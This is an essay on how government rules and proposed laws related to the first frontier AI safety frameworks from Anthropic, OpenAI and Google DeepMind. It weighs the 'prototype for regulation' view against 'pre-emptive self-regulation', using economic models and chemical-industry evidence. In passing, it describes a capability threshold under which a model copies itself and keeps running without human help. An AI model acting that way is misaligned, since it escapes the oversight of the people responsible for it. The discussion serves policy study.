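# How regulation, and the prospect of it, shaped the first frontier AI safety frameworks

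## The frameworks, the rules and the order in which they appeared

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea. No law required the early frameworks, but the White House, the European Union and the state of California were working on rules for the same models in the same months. It is not obvious how closely the two efforts were connected.

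### What a framework contains

Anthropic (2023) called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through either more computing power or better algorithms. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and put its own model, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 2 model may give some information relevant to bioweapons, but the information is either no better than what a search engine finds or too unreliable to be of much use.

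The stricter duties start at level 3. Suppose that access to a model would substantially raise the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what that person could do with search engines and textbooks. (Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) Then the company must have two sets of safeguards ready:

- Security, before it trains such a model. Terrorists, hacker groups and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and even a state should manage it only at significant expense.
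- Deployment safeguards, before anyone uses the model, inside the company or outside. World-class experts have to try to get seriously useful help with weapons out of it, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, and fail. Anthropic also has to run automated detection of misuse and patch newly discovered weaknesses quickly.

An if-then commitment is a promise to act if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Bioweapons were the first area Anthropic set out to build tests for. A model can also reach level 3 by showing early signs that it can copy itself and keep running without human help.

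The threshold concerns what a malicious person could make a model do, including things it refuses to do in normal use. Anthropic counts a model as level 3 if further work costing less than 1% of the original training would give it level 3 capabilities, because a thief could almost certainly remove the trained refusals for less than that.

A model can become dangerous during training, so Anthropic undertook to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without any improvement in training methods. It aimed to make the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just under the trigger at one test can then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still fall short of the dangerous level. If a test triggers before the security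 measures are ready, Anthropic has to pause training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has much the same structure but uses different terms. OpenAI rates each risk from low to critical. According to The Decoder's summary, the company may deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards is medium or lower, and may continue developing it only if the rating is high or lower.

Governments often used training compute as the trigger instead. Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers). A common approximation is six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators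 presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This compute threshold applies regardless of what the model can do. Anthropic also used compute, but only to decide when to test.

### Binding rules, voluntary commitments and proposals

A binding rule puts a legal duty on a developer. The main US example from this period is President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Executive orders mostly instruct government agencies, but this one also required companies with especially powerful models or computing clusters to disclose certain information to the government, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

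A voluntary commitment is a promise with no legal duty behind it. In July 2023, seven companies made a set of them, which the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the British research centre GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explicitly said how the results would affect the decision to release a model.

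The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks a voluntary public commitment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). But the company can also change the commitment. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy, after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a second version in October 2024 and a third in February 2026.

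Proposed laws bind nobody, but for most of a year developers had to plan for the chance that California's SB 1047 would become law. Its precursor was SB 294, which *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes as an intent bill. Legislators use such bills to gather reactions, and this one could not move through the normal process at that stage of the year. It ran to less than three pages, TIME reported, and Wiener had left the compute threshold blank. The full version came in February 2024 as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Both houses had passed it by the end of August, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to the legislative tracker BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

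| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces safety commitments by seven companies | Voluntary commitment |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies make the commitments | Voluntary commitment |
| 13 September 2023 | Senator Wiener unveils SB 294 in California | Proposal |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect | Company framework |
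| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request, before the Bletchley summit | Voluntary |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the executive order on AI | Binding in part |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act | Agreed, not yet law |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Company framework |
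| 7 February 2024 | Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047 | Proposal |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Company framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments, promising to publish frameworks | Voluntary commitment |
| Late August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 | Proposal, awaiting signature |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Proposal ends |
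| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's second version takes effect | Company framework |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order | Binding rule ends |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul commitments | Deadline |

### How to tell whether one shaped the other

If nobody had drafted or even floated a rule when a company wrote its framework, the rule did not shape the framework. If the rule came first, that is much weaker evidence that it did. SB 294 came out six days before Anthropic's policy, which is very little time to write some twenty pages and take them to a board. The bill would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state in advance how they would respond to signs of danger. Senator Scott Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on the bill and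 printed a supporting quote from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the centre's testing team and now the separate organisation METR, for "substantial advice" on its policy. A shared adviser is a simpler explanation than copying in either direction.

Shared wording is similarly weak evidence of who borrowed from whom, though it is good evidence of contact. METR sets passages from the company frameworks beside later legal texts, and they are plainly similar. Under California's SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, large developers must publish a framework covering the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has them define tiers of risk by what models can do. It would be surprising if nobody had borrowed anything. But legislators also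 borrow from each other. Wiener told reporters that SB 1047 drew heavily on Biden's executive order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. A phrase in a bill may therefore have come from a company, another government, or an older source that companies and legislators had both read, such as the biosafety levels.

The drafters' statements about their purpose settle less than they should. The fullest early statement is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR, then called ARC Evals, posted a week after Anthropic's policy, and it contains support for all three views of this history. METR presented RSPs as something safety-minded labs could do by themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers", but also hoped they would be a "testbed" for later regulation. It denied that it meant them as a substitute for regulation, in a paragraph it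 rewrote on 26 October 2023 because readers had worried that it did. The most quotable sentences about the purpose of RSPs are therefore partly a reply to critics. Anthropic, too, described influence in both directions. In its policy it credited "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US, and in the announcement it hoped to give policymakers "useful inspiration".

Later statements require even more caution because the speakers know how things turned out and are often promoting something. When Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", it was describing the bill's content but also reassuring people who had opposed the previous bill.

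The remaining evidence is how companies behaved, which is harder to misrepresent. If they wrote frameworks because they feared legislation, the frameworks should get stricter as a law approaches and looser once the threat has gone. This is hard to test because several pressures usually changed at once. The second version of Anthropic's framework took effect sixteen days after the SB 1047 veto, but a rewrite of that kind probably takes months, so much of the drafting presumably happened while the bill was still pending. By then Anthropic also had a year's experience with its own tests, and the Seoul deadline was four months away. A change in a framework is informative mainly when only one pressure has changed, or when the company moved against the pressure.

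### Three channels of influence

"Influence" covers at least three different mechanisms here, and they leave different traces.

One way regulation can influence companies is through anticipation, where a company acts on a rule that does not exist yet because it expects one. The Biden administration encouraged this. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was on its way. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It is less clear how much law they expected. In July 2023 the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and Congress was not close to passing a national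 law, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. The companies therefore had more reason to expect rules from Brussels than from Washington. A company that expects a rule may want to be ready for it or to make it look unnecessary, and it could publish the same document in either case.

A deadline can prompt companies to publish even without a law behind it. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists frameworks published around that summit by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, along with an update from Google DeepMind. OpenAI (2025) posted a progress report three days before the summit opened, pointing to its existing framework and promising a revision later in the year. The UK's request before Bletchley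 was a smaller case of the same thing, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the UK government refrained from regulating frontier development. A deadline can explain when a framework appeared, and sometimes whether it appeared at all, but it explains little about what the company put in it.

In the remaining channel, companies influence the law instead, when legislators use a framework as a template, whether or not the company wanted them to. SB 53 is the obvious example. A developer might publish a framework hoping to keep legislators away, then find two years later that they have made a version of it compulsory, so the eventual law is weak evidence about the developer's original motive.

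There are three competing explanations for the frameworks. The first is that they were prototypes for regulation, in which developers and their advisers voluntarily tried out procedures that they expected or wanted governments to make compulsory. The second is that they were pre-emptive self-regulation, in which companies restrained themselves so that binding rules would seem less necessary or turn out weaker. The third is that the design came from safety advocates in and around the companies, who would have pushed for something similar whatever legislators did.

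## The view that the frameworks were prototypes for regulation

Several of the people behind the first frameworks described them as trial versions of later rules. The best-known statement is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023 that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

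### How its supporters made the case

METR had set out the reasoning five weeks earlier. It wanted governments eventually to require tests for dangerous capabilities, and to restrict a model when nothing else would contain the risk. But somebody first had to settle many details, such as which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protective measures each capability calls for. Companies could try out answers quickly, and METR expected more than one developer to have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the companies found out what was impractical, and regulators could eventually borrow the procedures and hire the people who had run them. METR thought outsiders would probably want more safety than developers had imposed on themselves, so it did not expect the law simply to copy the companies' policies.

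METR added its denial that RSPs were a substitute for regulation when it revised its opening on 26 October. Zach Stein-Perlman's *ARC Evals* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 September, preserves the original opening. In it METR called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward for reducing risks of major catastrophes" and looked forward to policies that "aren't unduly burdensome". It also described RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry. In the revision, METR replaced the praise with a narrower claim, that wide adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk compared with business as usual. It also changed "middle ground" to "broad appeal" and said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

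According to METR's footnote, readers worried not only about regulation but also that people would consider conditional pauses as good as an immediate pause would be if the world could reliably achieve one. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's copy wanted METR to say clearly that RSPs might be sensible for a lab or nation to adopt on its own but still be inadequate as a target for global coordination.

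METR used the same wording in both versions for the passage that calls voluntary RSPs a "testbed" for future regulation. The hope of informing later rules therefore goes back to the first days of RSPs.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design of RSPs, published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) two days before the edit. It argued that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. He still expected the policies to help by giving regulators information about existing practice, getting people used to the idea that serious precautions may be necessary, and building up experience that many forms of regulation would need. His support was conditional: "If I instead thought it would make regulation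 harder, I would have significant reservations." He also admitted that he was not an expert on this and was relying partly on his impression of what policy people thought.

Amodei did not want Anthropic's policy written literally into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He hoped governments would take the best elements of several companies' policies and turn them into "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". That required other companies to have policies too, and Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the UK government before the summit, that it would like every frontier developer to adopt one.

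Holden Karnofsky gave the most detailed version of this view a year later, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It lists "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation" among the benefits of such commitments. Karnofsky had helped METR with the framing of RSPs. He had also disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

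One of Karnofsky's examples shows what needed prototyping. A company promises strict safeguards once a model could advise a malicious novice well enough to produce and release a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a better than 10% chance of success. The direct test would be to give such people the model and see whether they succeed, which is out of the question. Researchers could instead have volunteers work in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests at the time were much simpler, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but the company learns much less from a good score, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the real work.

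Karnofsky also gave a rough schedule. Companies and others would publish commitments and try them out for a year or two. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could regulate once the practices were mature enough, perhaps in as little as two years. He thought it was probably too early to require companies to follow specific if-then commitments, but he wanted governments eventually to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

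These statements are not four independent pieces of evidence. METR, Christiano and Karnofsky worked on the idea together, and METR's edit, Christiano's post and Amodei's speech all fall within nine days, when critics were asking this very question. There is also little evidence here that other companies thought the same way. In the announcements that the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, OpenAI called its framework a "living document" and Google DeepMind called its own "exploratory". Both expected to learn from their frameworks and revise them, but a company could say that about almost any new policy.

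### Anthropic's and Karnofsky's verdicts in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it listed four ways it had hoped the original would work and assessed how well each had worked out.

| What Anthropic had hoped for | Its assessment |
|---|---|
| Pressure inside the company: safeguards become a requirement for training and launching models | Worked. Anthropic built better filters against chemical and biological weapons content and activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 |
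| A "race to the top": other companies adopt similar policies, which become industry standards or inform laws | Worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some governments began to require frameworks |
| More agreement about the risks: when a model reaches a threshold, the evidence persuades other companies and governments to act | Mostly did not work. It was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold |
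| Government help with later safeguards that one company could not manage alone | Has not come. Government action has been slow, and some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible without collective action |

Anthropic did not grade the last of these separately, but its remarks about how slowly governments have acted and the limits of acting alone leave little doubt that it fell short.

Anthropic was assessing its own policy, and its claim about the race to the top is the hardest to check. The UK government had asked companies for safety policies before OpenAI published its framework, so Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. Anthropic also seems to have lowered its standard for success in shaping law. It now says that encouraging "rigorous transparency frameworks" was exactly what its policy had set out to do. In 2023, Amodei had hoped for testing and auditing with accountability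 and oversight, which is more demanding.

The same month, Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then and led the rewrite, recalled three goals for RSPs: making companies work urgently on safeguards, creating a testbed for practices that could feed into policy, and building agreement about the risks. The testbed could work without unbreakable promises, because a government would find it politically and practically easier to require a safeguard that many large developers had already adopted, or at least agreed mattered.

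His verdict on that goal was mixed. A requirement to have something like an RSP is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or nearly passed. But he did not think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions.

### Testing the argument

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Regulators in 2023 had no tested procedures for finding dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards were enough.
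2. Companies could write such procedures and try them out sooner than governments could.
3. Legislators are more willing to require what companies already do.
4. Early company frameworks therefore make later law better and more likely.

Neither regulators nor the companies had tested procedures. Christiano, who thought Anthropic's policy was a significant step in the right direction, called its evaluations "extremely rough and preliminary". More than two years of practice did not fix this. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good evidence that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

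According to a blunter comment posted later under Stein-Perlman's copy, nobody knows how to write an RSP that is predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak. It is reasonable for a prototype to reveal this problem, but it means that the companies had no reliable threshold to give regulators.

Governments also had options that depended less on such tests. Christiano suggested that they could require extra protective measures before a company trains a model larger than any existing one, or limit how fast effective training compute grows. He thought a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. The lack of test procedures was therefore a good reason not to write rules that relied on them in 2023, but a much weaker reason not to regulate at all.

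The claim about speed holds for writing a framework. Amodei said he spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, while a co-founder spent half of theirs. If those months ran up to publication, the work began around June 2023, well before SB 294 became public. OpenAI followed in December, about as quickly as METR had hoped.

Trying a framework out took much longer. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards twenty months after it first described them. By then EU negotiators had already agreed the AI Act, and Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Lawmakers looking for a template in 2024 could borrow from several documents, but there was almost no experience of applying the parts that would burden a company.

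Legislators do seem to prefer to require what companies already do. Besides SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, Anthropic points to New York's RAISE Act, which also makes frontier developers publish a framework. Karnofsky concluded from his own policy discussions that officials care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. However, matching existing practice doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required written safety plans, even though three leading developers already had them.

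This preference is awkward for people who hold the prototype view, because they also expected governments to go further than the companies. If legislators mostly require what companies already do, company practice becomes close to a ceiling. Karnofsky had considered this possibility. He hoped voluntary practice would be a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and thought it might be the best anyone could get otherwise. He now puts more weight on getting companies to adopt safeguards that do not slow them down, so that governments can require more of those safeguards over time.

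It is harder to judge whether the frameworks made law more likely, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. They did supply a format that other people found useful. When a group of academics proposed a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses, the newsletter Transformer noted its striking resemblance to if-then commitments. At the federal level in the US, however, Anthropic says that safety discussions have yet to gain meaningful traction and describes a shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. That shift may have had little to do with company frameworks, so it does not settle whether Christiano's condition was met.

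It is also unclear whether the resulting law is better. One reader replied to Christiano that Anthropic had invented a risk-management framework and ignored established, more comprehensive methods. If governments enforced that framework, they would also adopt the company's choice of risks, which was catastrophes that a model causes directly. The reader called this regulatory capture, meaning that regulated companies shape the rules in their own interest. METR's plan partly addressed this problem, because outsiders would compare several frameworks before anyone based a law on them, and the frameworks did differ. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI and Anthropic specified which safeguards went with which capability level, whereas Google DeepMind at first left this to be decided case by case. But comparing frameworks is only useful where the companies disagree, and all three had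 built theirs around severe risks from individual models.

Another weakness of the argument is that it is hard to say when governments should stop waiting for proven procedures if new models keep arriving before the studies of the old ones are finished. Under Karnofsky's schedule, regulation would follow in perhaps two years, around September 2026 at the earliest. California passed SB 53 earlier, in 2025, but by Karnofsky's own later account, neither it nor any other law came close to requiring the ambitious safeguards that the trial period was meant to make practical.

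## The view that the frameworks were meant to forestall binding rules

If legislators mostly require what companies already do, companies have a reason to set their own practices early. The view that the frameworks were pre-emptive self-regulation starts from this incentive. Critics raised this concern within weeks of Anthropic publishing its policy, and economists had described the same behaviour in other industries more than two decades earlier.

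### What the critics objected to

Siméon Campos wrote the most detailed early critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), after about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies. He argued that RSPs skip the step on which the rest of risk management depends, which is deciding how likely and how severe a risk can be and still be acceptable. An organisation should set that limit first, then list what could go wrong, estimate each risk, and keep changing the project until the estimates fall below the limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, wants the calculated chance of core damage in a reactor to be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year.

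Anthropic's policy had no such number. It called a level 3 model "unlikely" to survive on its own outside the company's control, and Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. METR had suggested a bioweapons threshold at which a model lets most people with a life sciences degree do what otherwise takes a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them. Nobody can answer that without a stated limit on the risk, so in practice the company decides what is acceptable.

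He also objected to what he called the "white knight clause". METR's proposal left room for a company to go past its own limits if it believed that less careful rivals were the greater danger, provided it justified this to its board, its employees and the authorities. Campos thought every developer would consider itself the careful one. (Anthropic, he acknowledged, had adopted only a weakened version.)

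Late in his argument, Campos argued that an ambitious RSP and a weak one look much alike to policymakers, because they differ in details that nobody has quantified. He expected companies to promote weak RSPs as a model for law by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and bad for innovation. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each would open with a statement that governments should not adopt it as public policy, and would link to rules that its authors considered sufficient.

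Campos was recommending the methods of his own field, and he admitted that many experts find the existing international standards weak. More importantly for this history, he predicted how RSPs would affect policy but offered no evidence that Anthropic or METR wanted that result.

Other critics thought that promoting RSPs was already drawing effort away from legislation. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, whereas RSPs were a concrete proposal. Some readers replied that an open letter had set out a definite proposal, a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Others felt that advocates of RSPs were steering people away from moratoriums, licensing and limits on computing power. One worry was that an inadequate policy might look adequate to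 a government. Critics Considered this worse than an obviously inadequate policy, which would at least leave the pressure for a law in place.

Hubinger replied to Campos that everybody agreed current RSPs were insufficient. They disagreed about whether putting RSPs into law would make it easier to pass better laws later. Hubinger thought it would, because opportunities to legislate would keep arising as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there would be too little time to revise a bad first law. Hubinger has been right about the opportunities so far, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 and then SB 53 within two years. It is still unclear whether the early frameworks made those bills stronger or weaker.

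Criticism from outside the AI safety community has focused on who holds power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates the developers' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design in its sample. Companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results, and no institution can make them delay or withdraw a model. This control explains why a company might like such an arrangement, but an economic argument is needed to explain why it would restrain itself at all.

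### Why a company would restrain itself

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett supplied that argument in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They had worked it out in a 1998 working paper of the same title, using pollution as the example, as a game in three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution control to install voluntarily.
2. Consumers, who dislike both pollution and high prices, see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard.
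3. Firms produce and sell under whatever rules have resulted.

Campaigning is expensive. People have to find out what the pollution does to them, agree on what to demand, and then outweigh the firms' lobbyists. They will therefore stay at home if

value of the voluntary controls ≥ value of the controls a campaign would win − cost of organising − cost of lobbying.

Suppose a campaign would win consumers controls worth 10 to them and cost them 4. Voluntary controls worth 6 would leave them just as well off, so they would have no reason to campaign, and firms would do less than the law would have required. Firms will offer those controls if doing so costs them less than fighting the campaign and complying with the resulting law.

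A stronger threat of regulation does not always produce more voluntary restraint. When organising a campaign for binding rules is so difficult that nobody will do it, firms can safely do nothing. As organising gets easier, they have to offer more. If it gets easy enough, preventing a campaign through voluntary controls may cost firms more than fighting it, and they may abandon those controls altogether.

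Forestalling a law does not necessarily leave the public worse off. Maxwell and his colleagues show that, under certain conditions on how lobbying works, consumers gain too, because they could have fought for a law and preferred not to. But Egorov and Harstad (2017), using a model that includes activists and boycotts, found that when there is an active regulator, firms that regulate themselves to pre-empt it benefit at the activists' expense, and the possibility of self-regulation also causes delay.

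The 1998 paper assumes that voluntary controls are binding, for example because a firm has built them into its factory, and this assumption fits AI badly. According to a footnote, non-binding restraint has no strategic effect. Sensible campaigners would keep up the pressure if firms could drop the controls once it eased. A framework that a company can rewrite should therefore be a poor way to forestall a law.

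There are two ways around this. A company can stake its reputation on the framework, which Maxwell and his colleagues count as a form of commitment if the link between the two is irrevocable. Alternatively, the audience may fail to notice how little the framework binds the company, as Campos feared. Critics who say that the frameworks did little to bind companies but still held off legislation must assume that the audience made this mistake.

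### A worked example, with and without rivals

Suppose a law would cost a developer 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, for an expected cost of 50. If publishing a framework costs 15 and cuts that chance to 20%, the total expected cost falls to 35, with 15 for the framework and 20 from the law. The developer would then have a financial reason to publish even if it cared nothing about safety.

However, a law would also apply to a developer's rivals, so they would benefit from preventing it whether or not they published frameworks themselves. Suppose five identical developers' frameworks together cut the chance of a law from 50% to 20%. Each framework might lower the chance by six percentage points, or legislators might be impressed only if all five developers publish, with the chance otherwise staying at 50%. The table gives one developer's expected cost in each case.

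| How frameworks affect the law | What the other four do | This developer publishes | This developer stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cuts the chance by 6 points | All publish | 15 + 20 = 35 | 26 |
| Each cuts the chance by 6 points | None publishes | 15 + 44 = 59 | 50 |
| Only all five together have an effect | All publish | 15 + 20 = 35 | 50 |
| Only all five together have an effect | None publishes | 15 + 50 = 65 | 50 |

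If each framework counts separately, a developer always loses less by not publishing one. None of the five publishes, and each expects to lose 50 when it could have been 35. If only a complete set counts, the last developer has good reason to join, but nobody wants to go first without some assurance that the others will follow. Maxwell and his colleagues find something similar in their model. Firms acting separately can still forestall a law, but only when campaigning is so expensive that a fairly small amount of restraint is enough. Firms that coordinate can forestall one in more cases.

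Some evidence suggests that it matters whether nearly every company takes part. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

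Anthropic's decision to go first is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid a law, because a developer that publishes alone loses money in both versions of the example. Anthropic may have expected others to follow, or it may have wanted the safeguards anyway, in which case the framework cost it much less than 15. It wanted every frontier developer to adopt a policy, which fits the theory, but a company worried about other developers' models would want the same thing.

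The companies that came later had less of this problem because governments coordinated them. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at Seoul at the same time, each knowing that the others had promised too. But they still had to write the frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks it counted were announced in 2025, after the SB 1047 veto.

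### Evidence from the chemical industry

Maxwell and his colleagues tested their theory on US factories' releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although the chemicals were unregulated at the time. A federal law had recently made companies report their releases, and the government published the figures. Campaigners could easily find out what a factory was releasing, so the threat of regulation had presumably grown.

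The economists measured the threat in each state by the number of members of two large conservation groups per thousand residents. They compared this with the chemicals released per dollar of output in the main polluting industries. Pollution might itself affect who joins such groups or where they live, so the economists used the membership predicted from each state's education, voting and other characteristics. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a reduction equal to about 5% of the average release rate.

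This supports the idea that pressure leads companies to restrain themselves, but it isn't direct evidence that they feared legislation. In a state with many conservationists, companies may also have been responding to complaints from neighbours or concerns among customers. The study also can't show that the restraint prevented any law.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to the AI frameworks. The industry's US trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of chemical companies had collapsed by then. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board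 members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They estimated how much each facility would be expected to pollute given its size and branch of the industry, weighting chemicals by toxicity, and then tracked how far its actual pollution was above or below that estimate.

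Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but found no sign that it helped.

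Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the test using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They corrected more carefully for the fact that firms choose whether to join, partly by predicting a firm's membership from the circumstances of its other plants. They also found no reduction on average, and in several versions of the analysis members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to similar non-members.

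King and Lenox suggest that a company might join and then do little when outsiders cannot tell how well each company is doing, because membership then works as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. They contrast this with the US nuclear industry's self-regulation, where a government regulator could inspect plants and shut them down. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks and some outside threat to discipline members.

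AI frameworks before 2025 had much in common with Responsible Care, including self-assessment and company-defined targets. This parallel is a reason to doubt that signing a framework is enough to change a company's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether frameworks forestall binding rules, since neither study examined whether Responsible Care had prevented any law from passing.

### What the theory predicts for AI

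A company that publishes a framework mainly to avoid a law should behave in certain ways. Unfortunately, most of them have another possible explanation.

| What one would expect to see | Why it would help to forestall a law | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vague duties | They cost little, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has met them | Nobody knew how to set precise thresholds |
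| A right to amend | The company can relax the framework if it becomes expensive | A first attempt needs correcting |
| Joint adoption, with pressure on companies that hold out | One holdout gets a free ride and may spoil the effect | One company's safeguards do not make another's models safe |
| Opposition to making the framework compulsory | A law adds penalties and takes away discretion | The bill contains other things the company dislikes |
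| Weaker commitments once the threat has passed | There is no longer a law to avoid | Competition has increased, or experience has shown a safeguard to be unnecessary |

Vague duties and a right to amend are poor tests of this view. The prototype view predicts them just as well, and in the economists' model they would make a framework less effective at forestalling a law. Companies' record on earlier promises is a somewhat better test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies had done best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark more easily than they can inspect a company's security. But companies may have fallen short on security because it is difficult to defend against serious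 attackers.

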